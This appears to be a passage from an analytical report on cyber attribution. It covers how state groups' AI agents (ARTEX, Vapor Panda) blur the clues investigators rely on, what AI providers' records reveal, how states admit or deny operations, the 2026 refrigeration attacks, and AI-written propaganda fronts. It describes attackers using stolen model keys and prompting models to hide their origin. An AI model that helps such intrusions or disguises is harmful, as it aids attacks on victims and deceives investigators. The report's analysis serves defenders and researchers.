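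Shared tools also make it harder to tell who carried out an attack. Bureau of AI's *Microsoft said Chinese and North Korean state hackers, including Salt Typhoon* (2026) lists two Chinese and two North Korean state groups among the users of ARTEX, along with others that Microsoft had named before. Finding ARTEX in a network therefore doesn't even show which country to suspect. When somebody used it to steal data from South Korean financial organisations, CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* listed the culprit as an "unknown threat actor".

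Groups shared tools before AI, though. In *Surfacing a Hydra*, a conference presentation on a Chinese-aligned espionage campaign in South-East Asia, Demboski (2024) called the initial attribution "puzzling" because the intruders' activity overlapped with that of six known groups. Besides using ARTEX, Vapor Panda installed BLOODALCHEMY, a program descended from an older Chinese espionage tool called ShadowPad. Several groups have used that family of tools, so finding BLOODALCHEMY reduces the number of suspects but does not identify the group responsible.

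AI has made language easier to fake. Spelling mistakes and awkward phrases used to suggest a writer's mother tongue, but a model can now remove them or add somebody else's. Yet people still have to instruct their AI agents, and they tend to use the language they find easiest. The orders that CrowdStrike recovered were in Chinese. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that one of them referred to CrowdStrike's own product by a nickname that Chinese security testers use. A foreign impostor could have learned the nickname, but would have had to plant it in private orders and hope that someone found them. Olympic Destroyer is a reason not to rule this out, but it seems less likely than an operator simply writing to his own tools.

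Working hours have lost most of their value as evidence where AI agents enter the commands. Microsoft, quoted in Burke (2026), *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, points out that agents can work "around the clock, on weekends, and on holidays". A person entering 40 commands an hour over an eight-hour day leaves a record of 320 commands, and the gaps between days show when he sleeps. Agents entering 1,500 an hour without a break leave 36,000 a day and no such gaps. The orders people give the agents can still show a working day, if investigators find them. Vapor Panda's orders carried timestamps in China Standard Time, but anyone can choose that setting on a computer, and Taiwan and Singapore keep the same time. Intruders could also tamper with timestamps before AI. CrowdStrike's *MURKY PANDA trusted relationship threat in cloud* describes a group that altered them in its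 victims' systems to hinder attribution.

An intruder's traits include the order in which he works, the shortcuts he prefers and his level of skill. AI agents replace many of these traits with their own, so two unrelated groups that use the same model and framework could look alike. Skill was an especially useful clue because only well-funded organisations could sustain a complicated campaign against many victims. Anthropic now says sophistication is no longer "a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". One of its examples is a French-speaking hacktivist who, apparently working alone, used Claude to help attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks.

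Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and describes them as untypical, so they cannot be used to estimate how many lone attackers now work at the level of a state. But even a few such attackers mean that an investigator can no longer rule out individuals just because an operation is complex.

AI mostly doesn't change which targets a government chooses, because it doesn't change what the government wants to know. The Russian group went after Ukrainian officials and the makers of drone components. Meyers said Vapor Panda's victims were in sectors and regions that Beijing considers economically or politically important. The choice of targets can suggest who was responsible, but several governments may want to read the same foreign ministry's mail. This evidence could also become weaker as attacks take less work, because a group that can attack 200 targets can include some it doesn't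 care about.

The Changsha group shows that targets can be confusing evidence of who is behind an operation. Its agents examined the networks of foreign governments and collected American military documents, which looks like work for Chinese intelligence. But Anthropic found that when the group's members broke into networks themselves, all their victims were inside China.

AI has most clearly added to the evidence that attackers leave by mistake. An operator who types commands may leave only fragments of them behind, but an agent needs written instructions, lists of targets and a record of what it has already tried. These have to be stored on a computer, and the operator can fail to protect them. Vapor Panda's controller intermittently exposed its tools, target files and transcripts. Bot Mutiny reports that the attacker of the South Korean banks left records of his sessions with Claude in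 open directories. Trend Micro used leaked conversations with an AI agent, along with published technical traces, to establish that a group it was tracking had broken into six Mexican government bodies over the new year of 2026.

These examples make intruders look more careless than they are, because groups that protect their records do not appear among them. They also arose because the tools are new and people are still learning to use them. A security service that has read about Vapor Panda's controller will presumably guard its own controller more closely.

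Changing an attack's code does not remove the evidence that human sources can provide. A defector or an intercepted conversation can identify the sponsor whether people or machines carried out the attack. AI reduces this evidence only indirectly, because fewer people know about the operation.

### The company that hosts the model

AI has also created a source of evidence that investigators of earlier intrusions did not have. Someone who uses a model such as Claude over the internet sends every instruction to the provider's computers, where the provider can keep and examine it. The provider can also see which account sent the instructions, when, and from which IP addresses.

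A victim's investigators work backwards from the damage, but the AI provider sees the attack from the attacker's side, including failed attempts and targets he only considered. Previously, an intelligence agency might have had to break into the attacker's computers to learn as much. In the Russian case, Anthropic could describe the targets the group had discussed while planning as well as those it had attacked.

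In the Changsha case, Anthropic identified two of the operators as undergraduates studying computing at a university in Hunan province. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations at another. Anthropic doesn't explain how it learned these facts. A victim's network is unlikely to have contained them, but people who use an AI model for attacks may also use it for much else.

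A provider can nevertheless identify the wrong person, because the owner of an account, like the owner of a server, may have had nothing to do with the attack. The French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign for a month on stolen access keys, the codes that let customers use a model, so his requests appeared under the names of legitimate customers. Anthropic says this "cover" is one reason criminals steal such keys. Resellers also sell access to models, and the provider may then know the reseller but not the person giving the instructions.

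An AI provider has its own interests in choosing which cases of misuse to publish. It has reasons to show that it catches misuse and to avoid revealing how, and its customers' privacy limits what it can release. An American company would probably find it harder to expose an American intelligence operation than a Chinese or Russian one, for legal and commercial reasons. Reports from American providers are therefore good evidence about particular cases but a poor guide to which states use AI most.

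Some companies can combine an AI provider's evidence with a victim's. Google hosts its own Gemini models and also investigates break-ins through its security firm, Mandiant. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in September, therefore covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools. When both kinds of evidence point to the same group, the attribution is much stronger than either could support alone, because the intruder would have had to deceive both the victim and the AI provider.

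### Lee's argument about Chinese models

Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that Chinese AI removes this source of evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on criminals and spies who use their models, but the companies behind Chinese models do not, so attacks that use those models are harder to trace and stop. Lee cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups more than doubled their volume of attacks after using DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and other open models for part of the work.

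A group that runs an open-weight model itself leaves no record with any provider. If it uses a model hosted by a Chinese company, the company may well have a record. Foreign investigators cannot expect to see that record, but the Chinese government might be able to. A Chinese group hiding from Taiwan would not mind this, but a Russian or Iranian group might hesitate to let Beijing read its plans.

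Even a record in China can reach outsiders unexpectedly. Anthropic says that two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own, so people who thought they were using a Chinese model were sending their data to an American company. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, reports that the material this exposed included surveillance footage of a person being tracked, from a user who probably belonged to China's army. Investigators cannot count on such an accident, and it could not happen to someone running a model on an isolated computer.

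Vapor Panda is the best test of the argument. The group relied mainly on DeepSeek, and CrowdStrike still attributed the campaign within two weeks of its start. CrowdStrike had the malware, the group's choice of victims and the exposed controller, and it had been tracking the group since 2021. TeamT5's own finding also counts against a strong version of the argument, because the firm could not have known that state-affiliated groups were using DeepSeek without identifying them by other means.

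Until recently, investigators also normally identified who was behind an operation without a model provider's help. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the websites of a network-scanning service and a traffic relay built by a group of contractors. The group had operated since May 2018 and worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The American authorities established this without reading anyone's conversations with an AI model, though the service had run for eight years before they shut it down.

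The Taiwanese case fits Lee's view better. Dream could not tell which model the agents had used, so there was no provider to ask, and no group has been publicly identified. But Dream also did not connect the operation with a known group's malware or servers. If it had, identifying the model would have mattered much less.

Lee seems right that a valuable source of evidence disappears when attackers use open-weight or Chinese-hosted models. The loss is mainly of early warning and the power to interrupt, since a provider can close an account in the middle of a campaign and alert targets the attacker has not yet reached. It is less clear that attribution itself becomes much harder. Published attributions are a biased test of this, because companies are more likely to announce the cases they have solved. A fairer test would follow every serious intrusion over several years, solved or not, and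 compare those that used hosted American models with the rest. The attackers in both sets would have to be similarly careful, since careful attackers are more likely to run their own models.

Groups may also find it inconvenient to give up hosted models entirely. Vapor Panda supplemented DeepSeek with a second, commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. The company that provides that model probably has a record of part of the campaign.

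### AI on the investigators' side

Investigators can use the same technology, most obviously to read large volumes of text. In a single intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents processed about 1.4 billion tokens (fragments of text), equivalent to roughly a billion English words, or more than thirty years of full-time reading for one person. Much of this was probably repetition, because agents have to reread material at each step, but even a small part would overwhelm a team of analysts. A model can search such records for names, slang, time stamps and signs that a different person has taken over.

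AI can also compare a new program with thousands of old ones. Kaspersky's discovery about the Rich header depended on a specialist noticing that two parts of one program did not fit together. Software could run that check on every suspicious program and examine many other details that nobody has time to check by hand. This would make it easier to expose a forger who gets one thing wrong, as the attackers of the Olympics did.

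Research on AI-written code suggests that models have recognisable styles. Bisztray, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, trained a classifier on C programs written by different models. It identified which of five leading models had written a program about 95 per cent of the time, and could distinguish two closely related OpenAI models. The programs were short, undisguised source code, but malware usually reaches investigators after a compiler has turned it into machine instructions, which removes much of the style.

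Even a perfect classifier would identify only the model, not the person who used it. If thousands of groups use DeepSeek, learning that it wrote a piece of malware rules out almost no one. Identifying the model would be more useful if it were hosted, because investigators would know which company to ask for records. The result could also expose a contradiction, for example if code supposedly from 2019 had the style of a model released in 2025.

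Using models to make the final judgement is risky because they learn about hacking groups largely from published reports, which an impostor would also copy. A model may find that an intrusion closely matches those reports because somebody used them to design the intrusion. Investigators can reduce this risk by giving more weight to details that have never been made public and by keeping some of them secret, but this makes their conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

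### Machine, organisation and government

AI has had the least effect on identifying which machine carried out an attack. Defenders can still follow connections from one computer to the next, and intruders still hide behind other people's machines. Attackers who use stolen access keys also add an innocent customer, the account's owner, to the chain. Fast AI agents leave defenders less time to preserve evidence before a server disappears. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that Storm-0940, another group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese government, several times gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim. The main remedy is faster record-keeping.

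It has become harder to identify the organisation behind an intrusion, at least when the intruders are careful. Investigators use code, language, working hours, habits and skill to link an intrusion to a known group, and AI has weakened all of these clues. They can still use the choice of targets, human sources, the intruders' mistakes and a provider's records, where they exist. Groups well known to investigators that keep using their old malware alongside the new agents will probably remain identifiable for some time. A new group with no history is much harder to identify. The organisation responsible can also be in doubt without AI. When somebody tampered with refrigeration systems across Europe in November 2026, suspicion fell on both Russia and Iran, although Sabin (2026), in *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare*, found no clear evidence that the attackers had used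 AI.

Whether a government gave the order was always the hardest question, and AI changes the evidence for it only slightly. Transcripts of what an operator told his agents can reveal his aims in great detail, but they are unlikely to include what an official told him. The Nanjing company's client list shows that Chinese state bodies paid it, but not which of them, if any, asked for a particular intrusion. The two students in Changsha could have been working for the state, hoping to sell it something, or building experience for a job interview. Anthropic knew their field of study and one of their previous employers, but its published account does not establish which of these they were doing.

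## Who reveals an operation and who admits one

After the French satirical weekly Charlie Hebdo republished its cartoons of the Prophet Muhammad in September 2020, the Iranian cyber unit Shahid Shoostari planned to attack it, apparently in revenge. Lab Dookhtegan, a group that presents itself as dissident Iranian hackers, revealed the plan in 2021. France did not confirm it until 9 November 2026, when its intelligence and cyber agencies published a joint report, CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026). The agencies also blamed the unit for breaking into the weekly's online shop in January 2023 and for trying to hijack a French company's video screens during the 2024 Paris Olympics.

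Others spoke before the French government in those cases too. Microsoft named the group behind the shop case in February 2023, and American and Israeli agencies described the attempt on the Olympic screens in October 2024. French investigators had begun work on the Olympic case within days of the break-in, so they probably knew a good deal about the culprits long before their government said anything.

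### Why victims speak or stay silent

In *Public attribution of cyber intrusions* (2020), the political scientist Florian Egloff distinguishes finding an attacker from naming it. Investigators try to work out what happened. A government that names the attacker tries to influence how others interpret what happened, and its audience often includes more than the attacker. It may want allies to join in sanctions, for example, or other states to regard the act as unacceptable. Egloff and Max Smeets later advised governments to decide case by case whether to name an attacker, weighing the intelligence they would give away, the severity of the incident, their relations with other states, and what they intended to do afterward.

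These considerations partly explain the French delays. The Olympic attackers never got their images onto the screens, so the public had seen nothing that needed explaining. The attacks on hundreds of supermarkets in October 2026 were impossible to overlook, and the government had to speak about them. Disclosing the older cases at the same time added little risk and made the new one look like part of a campaign. France had also long preferred to raise such matters in private, and did not formally blame Russian military intelligence for cyberattacks until April 2025.

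A victim may also be embarrassed. *Saving Face in the Cyberspace*, by Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram, treats Gulf states' reactions to publicly known intrusions as efforts to protect their image. In 2012, for instance, malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the national oil company. The company stressed that oil production had not stopped. The interior ministry blamed a group working from four continents but did not name a state, although American officials were already pointing journalists towards Iran. Accusing Iran would have drawn attention to how much damage a rival had done and to the lack of any Saudi response.

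A government may also need to publicise an operation against it to save face. When hackers put false remarks by Qatar's ruler on the website of its state news agency in 2017, the government announced the break-in at once, because that was the only way to disown the remarks. It later blamed the neighbouring states that had cut ties with it, and the United Arab Emirates denied involvement. A government that wants to avoid embarrassment has reason to stay silent if people would think worse of it for having been hacked than for what the hackers made it appear to have done, and to disclose the hack if the opposite is true.

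### What the accused can say

In *#SorryNotSorry*, Joseph Brown and Tanisha Fazal (2021) found that states accused of cyber operations typically neither admit nor deny them. Instead, they refuse to comment or issue a "non-denial denial", which criticises the accusation without contradicting it. Brown and Fazal argue that remaining a suspect may make a state seem more capable and determined than it could otherwise prove, while avoiding the risk of escalation that an open admission would bring.

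Refusing to comment on covert operations works only if a state does it consistently. If a government denied every operation it had not carried out and declined to comment on the rest, each refusal would amount to a confession. It therefore has to refuse to comment on some operations it had no part in, and may get the credit or the blame for other people's work. The risk of blame makes the tactic less attractive to a state that fears punishment.

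In *Rethinking Secrecy in Cyberspace* (2018), Poznansky and Evan Perkoski argue that a state is most likely to claim an operation when it wants to coerce someone, since the victim has to know whose demands to meet. The state will usually make the claim privately, which lets the victim give in without public humiliation. Non-state groups more often claim their attacks in public, to show what they can do, influence opinion and attract recruits. The evidence comes from a small number of cases, and private claims are hard for scholars to find, so nobody knows how often states make them.

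Iran doesn't fit neatly on either side of that division. CERT-FR explains that Shahid Kaveh, another cyber unit of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, has several invented hacktivist groups that claim some of its attacks. One of them, CyberAveng3rs, claimed a campaign in November 2023 against equipment made by the Israeli company Unitronics. The unit also claimed a wave of sabotage in March and April 2026 that affected Israeli refrigeration equipment. Iran's government, however, routinely denies carrying out malicious cyber operations. The invented groups can frighten the public and advertise the unit's skill, while the foreign ministry can still deny everything to other governments. The groups have been much less effective as a disguise since American agencies publicly identified CyberAveng3rs with Shahid Kaveh earlier in 2026, but the ministry has kept up its denials.

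### Exposure by outsiders

An operation can become public even when the governments on both sides would prefer to keep it secret. Joseph and Poznansky (2018), in *Media technology, covert action, and the politics of exposure*, argue that leaders consider this risk before they act. Where more people have telephones, radios and newspapers, witnesses can pass on what they see, and a secret is less likely to last. They found that during the Cold War, the United States was less likely to intervene covertly in countries with denser communications.

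Such countries also tended to be richer and harder to destabilise, so fear of exposure may not explain the whole pattern. Covert action also need not die out now that nearly everyone carries a camera. Most of Cormac and Aldrich's examples of open secrets predate the internet, and the sponsors often continued despite the exposure. Better media technology probably discourages sponsors who need to stay hidden, but those who only need to avoid an official admission can tolerate being exposed.

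Journalists have usually depended on officials who were willing to talk. In June 2012 David Sanger of The New York Times reported, from interviews with people who had taken part, that the United States and Israel had made Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's centrifuges. Neither government officially admitted it. Such leaks can be a kind of acknowledgement, as with the American drone campaign in Yemen, or they can come from an official whose superiors would rather have kept quiet, and readers generally can't tell which.

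Open-source investigators, who work from public and leaked records, depend less on officials. In March 2018 two men poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, in the English city of Salisbury. British prosecutors charged them that September under the names in their passports, and Putin said they were civilians. Over the following weeks the investigative group Bellingcat and its Russian partner, The Insider, used leaked Russian databases to identify one as a colonel in military intelligence and the other as a military doctor. This suited the British government, because others published evidence and it did not have to reveal any of its own. Lab Dookhtegan's revelation about Charlie Hebdo worked against the French government, at least in principle, because it made public an accusation that France was not ready to make.

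### Whether companies expose their own side

Security companies often find an operation first because their software runs on the victims' computers. They could catch any government this way, but they name some governments more readily than others. CrowdStrike names hacking groups after animals that stand for their countries, such as a panda for China or a bear for Russia, but its public list has no animal for the United States.

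American companies have nevertheless described operations by the United States or its allies. Symantec published a detailed analysis of Stuxnet but warned readers against drawing conclusions about who had made it. In 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that a hacking campaign Google had exposed and disrupted was a Western government's counter-terrorism operation. Google had published the flaws that the hackers exploited but did not identify the hackers.

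Russian and Chinese companies have been more willing to describe American operations. Kaspersky reported in 2015 on the Equation Group, whose tools had close links to Stuxnet, and in 2018 on a campaign called Slingshot, which the news site CyberScoop then identified as an American military operation against jihadist groups. Kaspersky named no government in either report. In 2020 the Chinese company Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese organisations for eleven years. Major Chinese companies don't seem to publish comparable reports about Beijing. Kaspersky, however, did help expose a Russian false flag by showing that someone had forged the clue pointing to North Korea in the attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics.

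Patriotism and fear of losing government contracts are obvious explanations, but a company's customers also affect what it reports. *A tale of two cybers* (2021), by Maschmeyer, Ronald Deibert and Jon Lindsay, found that commercial reports largely neglect attacks on civil society, whose organisations seldom buy expensive cybersecurity services. An American company whose customers are mostly American and European will likewise see more Chinese operations than American ones. No one can count the reports that companies chose not to write, so the size of the bias is unknown. The known cases suggest that companies will sometimes publish the technical details of a friendly government's operation but very rarely name the government responsible. A public record built on their reports will therefore make Western governments look more restrained than they are.

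### The refrigeration attacks

A series of attacks on refrigerators in 2026 shows how slowly and narrowly governments assign blame, even when the damage is obvious. In *Iranian Hacks With Russian Characteristics*, Uren (2026) traces the series back to August, when freezers failed at commissaries, the grocery shops on American military bases.

| Date in 2026 | Target | Reported effects | Official public attribution by 13 November |
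|---|---|---|---|
| August | Commissaries on at least six US bases | Freezers stopped working | None |
| 11–12 October | About 700 French retail sites, plus some food businesses and small hydroelectric plants | Spoiled food, at least 15 fires | France blamed Iran's Shahid Kaveh unit on 9 November |
| 1–2 November | More than 115 shops in six European countries, with later reports from others | Spoiled food | None |
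| Early November, disclosed on the 4th | Three sites of the French national blood service | Staff moved some blood; no reported damage to it | None |

The October attack was the most destructive. Refrigerators reached 50°C for about six hours, according to ABC News' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026), and the Intermarché chain alone reported losing tens of millions of euros in a day. The November wave first came to light in Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Luxembourg, Ireland and Estonia. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) adds Portugal, Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania, and attempted attacks on British meat processors.

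At first nobody in authority would name a culprit. A spokeswoman for Belgium's cybersecurity agency told Martin (2026), in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*, that the attackers might never be identified. Many people outside government thought of Russia. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI's cyber division, told Sabin that Russia was "a reasonable first suspect" because the attacks were concentrated in Europe. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne noted that hackers aligned with Russia had previously claimed attacks on European refrigeration. But investigators reportedly suspected Iran over the American bases, and a few people saw signs of Iranian involvement in the European attacks as well.

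On 9 November France accused Iran of the October attack. This surprised Uren, who had thought the attacks "felt very Russian". Kaiser, though, had been talking about the November wave, and France did not say who was behind that. Martin (2026) noted the same day, in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, that the French report does not cover the November attacks, not even the one on France's own blood service. France's accusation is therefore no evidence that the first suspicion was wrong about November.

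A second attacker could have carried out the later attacks by copying the first, since by November anyone who followed the news knew that European refrigerators were vulnerable. The similar targets and method therefore do not establish that Iran was also responsible for the later attacks. Later that month, Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (2026) still described it as unclear whether the same hackers were responsible. The headline of The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026), published on 25 November, was broader than the French accusation.

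### The French evidence

The French agencies published four clues to who carried out the October attack. In the same period, the attackers used the same servers to survey other industrial equipment with methods that Shahid Kaveh had used since at least April. They searched for their targets with a tool that the unit habitually uses. CyberbanNews, a propaganda outlet connected with the unit, had publicised the attack by 13 October. Investigators also found traces of Farsi, Iran's main language, on the attackers' servers. The Paris prosecutor added that some internet addresses led to devices in Iran.

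Most of these clues would be weak on their own. Other hackers can use the same search tool, and anyone can leave a few words of Farsi behind. CyberbanNews could have read about the attack in the French press, which had covered it widely by then. The shared servers are better evidence because they connect this attack to other activity that investigators were already watching.

The agencies relied on the clues together, and the strength of the combined evidence depends on whether the clues are independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators initially put the chance that the unit was responsible at one in four, and that each of four clues is three times as likely to appear if it was. If the clues are independent, the odds go from 3 to 1 against to 27 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 96 per cent. If a single impostor could have planted all four, they count for little more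 than one clue, and the probability rises only to about 50 per cent.

An impostor would have struggled to plant all of this, since CyberbanNews chooses what it publishes. The two French intelligence services that contributed to the report presumably know more than it contains. The report names and pictures two commanders of the unit, including Reza Salarvand, whom no government had publicly identified before. The attribution therefore seems fairly strong, although outsiders have to take part of it on trust.

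### Iran's denial and the French response

Iran's mission to the United Nations did not answer Reuters' questions on 9 November. The next day, the foreign ministry said it "categorically rejects" France's accusation, according to The Brussels Times' *Iran deems French cyberattack accusations baseless* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran rejects France's accusation of involvement in cyberattack* (2026) reports that the ministry accused France of trying to distract people from its own "destructive policies" towards Iran and the region. This was an outright denial, unlike the evasive answers that Brown and Fazal found to be typical. Iran was already at war with the United States and Israel, and may have thought that remaining a suspect would bring it more danger than prestige.

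The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, summoned the Iranian ambassador and promised European sanctions and any other measures needed. Prosecutors opened a judicial investigation into the head of Shahid Kaveh, his two deputies and others still to be identified, and requested international arrest warrants. By 17 November the European Union was preparing a sanctions package, according to *EU prepares new Iran sanctions over supermarket cyberattacks* (Hammoud, 2026). The specific steps France announced were all diplomatic or legal, though Barrot did not rule out others.

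France publicly blamed Iran only minutes after Reuters reported that investigators privately suspected it, according to *French officials blame Iran for refrigerator hacks, vow retaliation* (Satter and Stargardter, 2026). Officials must have decided to name Iran before the story appeared, because they can't have written a joint report, prepared a criminal case and coordinated a foreign minister's statement in a few minutes. The story can have brought the announcement forward only slightly. Journalists have more influence when a government has not made up its mind. The American government, for example, had still not publicly blamed anyone for the commissaries weeks after the press reported suspicions of Iran.

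AI has not been shown to have played a part in these attacks. Sabin found no clear link to AI on 6 November, and the French report published three days later does not mention it. The attackers may still have used AI, but they did not obviously need it. The French controllers were exposed to the internet, and Sabin's sources blamed neglected security for the attacks.

### Britain's admission

That same November, General Sir Rob Magowan, who heads the command responsible for Britain's military cyber operations, openly acknowledged his own side's attacks. When Sky News asked whether the National Cyber Force, a joint unit of the armed forces and intelligence agencies, was conducting offensive operations, he replied, "Absolutely—and we've been clear about that," according to Newsweek.

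Newsweek and International Business Times' *Britain Confirms Cyber Operations Against 4 US Adversaries* (2026) both reported this as confirmation that Britain was attacking Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Magowan was a little more careful in his quoted remarks. He confirmed that Britain carries out offensive operations, described the four states as threats, and said they must understand that there would be "a cost" to their own operations. It is reasonable to infer that Britain operates against them, but he declined to identify any operation.

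Britain thus admitted to a practice but not to any particular act, whereas France had accused Iran of a particular act and Iran had denied it. Magowan's targets must guess which of their failures British operations caused. The force had already said in *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023) that adversaries may not realise a cyber operation is behind what they are experiencing, and that this ambiguity can increase its effect. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, had made a similar admission in 2022, when he said that the United States had carried out offensive operations in support of Ukraine.

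Advocates of openness argue that a threat cannot deter anyone who has not heard of it. Acknowledging an operation publicly may also reassure allies and voters that the state responds to attacks. A state that keeps every operation secret gives its rivals less reason to expect retaliation, especially if they mistake sabotage for an ordinary breakdown.

Jason Healey, a former director of cyber policy at the White House, told Newsweek that revealing cyber capabilities to deter attacks had been tried and had failed. He argued that few could doubt American skill after Stuxnet and Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance, yet attacks did not fall and America's rivals hurried to match it. He suspects that governments talk more openly about cyber operations because these have become a normal part of military work, and because publicity helps commands win bigger budgets and helps politicians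 look active.

Healey's history shows that a reputation for skill did not stop attacks, but it can't show how many there would have been without that reputation. Stuxnet and the Snowden leaks were also exposures, not warnings attached to a demand. A threat deters a state only if the state expects to fare better by holding back. Suppose a state expects British operations to do it 4 units of harm if it attacks Britain and 1 if it doesn't. Attacking then brings 3 more units of harm, so the state will hold back if it has less than that to gain. If it expects 4 units of harm whatever it does, British operations give it no reason to hold back. Magowan promised consequences for hostile operations, but he did not say which ones, or whether Britain would stop its own operations if the hostile ones stopped.

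Shahid Kaveh's record also supports Healey's doubts, at least about public naming. The American government had offered rewards of up to $10 million for information on six officials connected with the unit's 2023 attacks on water utilities. In September 2026 it offered another reward, for information on a man it accused of overseeing CyberAveng3rs' operations. The attack on French supermarkets followed within weeks. But Iran was at war by then, and its officers may have cared little about rewards or foreign arrest warrants. The same measures could work better on a state with more to lose.

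## Synthetic media as disguise and as false evidence

On 23 June 2025, while Israeli aircraft were bombing Evin Prison in Tehran, an account on X posted a video of an explosion at the prison's entrance. International news outlets republished it as real, and Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted it. The Israeli army confirmed the attack the same day, but the video was AI-generated. The account posed as an ordinary Iranian and belonged to a network of more than 50 false accounts. According to *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025), a report by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, the Israeli government or a contractor most likely ran the network.

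The video hid who was speaking and also gave false evidence of an event. Governments can also point to such videos when they claim that genuine footage of their own acts is fake. AI helps with all of this, but much more with disguise than with forging evidence that changes what a government does.

### Hiding the speaker

Propaganda is called white when its sponsor identifies itself, grey when its source is unclear, and black when it claims to come from somebody else. Black propaganda is in effect a false-flag operation carried out in words. Republishing a text can change its category. Articles on the website of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, are white propaganda, but they became black when DC Weekly, a website posing as an American news outlet, copied them.

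This kind of disguise used to take many people. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 that published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. A model can now write such items, translate them, adjust their tone, and supply faces and biographies for their invented authors. This helps small contractors as well as states. An investigator at the detection firm Alethea told Axios that cheaper production would let many more firms offer such services (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025), which would give governments more possible proxies.

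DC Weekly gives the best measurement of the change because researchers could compare its articles from before and after its operators adopted AI. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, the operators mostly copied other outlets' articles word for word. After that, they had an OpenAI model rewrite the articles and also used AI to score which stories were worth taking. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, and the articles covered a wider range of subjects.

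Wack and colleagues then showed articles about Ukraine from both periods to 880 Americans. The rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the site equally credible. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) had found a similar result in an earlier experiment. About 24 per cent of Americans who had read nothing agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 44 per cent of those who read a version by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. AI therefore made the DC Weekly operation bigger without making its articles more convincing, although other things may also have changed at the site that September.

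The AI articles mainly made DC Weekly look like a working newspaper, so that its operators could slip in a few carefully made false stories. AI may have been most useful here for writing this filler. One of the false stories, about Ukraine's president buying yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress.

The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site as part of a Russian operation in December 2023. A few articles still contained notes from the model, including one describing the text as critical of American support for the war. The notes showed what the operators had asked for, but not who they were. Several similar sites, posing as local news outlets in other American cities, appeared within months, and exposing a front does its sponsor little harm if replacing it costs almost nothing.

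### Tracing the fronts

The Iranian network was harder to trace to a government. Darren Linvill of Clemson University first noticed 37 accounts that used stolen photographs and identical strings of hashtags, and posted at the same hours, mostly from desktop computers. The accounts all dated from 2023 but had posted almost nothing until January 2025. These patterns were good evidence that one professional team ran the accounts, but they did not show who the team worked for.

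Fittarelli and colleagues compared Israel, the United States and some other government as possible sponsors. They relied most on timing. The air strikes on the prison lasted from 11:17 to 12:18, and the fake video appeared at 12:05. They thought it very unlikely that anyone without advance knowledge of the attack could have made and posted it so quickly. They judged it highly likely that Israel was responsible and less likely that the United States was, but could not settle the matter.

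Their conclusion is reasonable, though some of the supporting evidence is weak. Sa'ar may simply have believed the video was real, as journalists did. The posting hours match a working day in Israel, but also in much of the Middle East and Eastern Europe. The timing is stronger evidence. A team with no warning would have had 48 minutes from the first strike to make a few seconds of film, which was difficult in 2025. As video models get faster and better, this will become easier, and similar timing will be weaker evidence that someone knew of a strike in advance.

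OpenAI has found other fronts because their operators used its models. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes accounts that promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed expert community in Israel. The operators told ChatGPT to remove any sign that they were Russian. But the institute's website, which they had not written with ChatGPT, called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. One listed author did not know the site was using her name until Fortune (2026) contacted her. The institute says it is a genuine think tank. Some real people in Israel may also have represented it, and OpenAI could not establish their relationship with the operators in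 Russia.

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a more ambitious Russian front, the "Social Research Center", which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America but mostly served to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It employed local people who did real research. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Such employees make a better disguise than an AI persona because they can sincerely deny working for a foreign government. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

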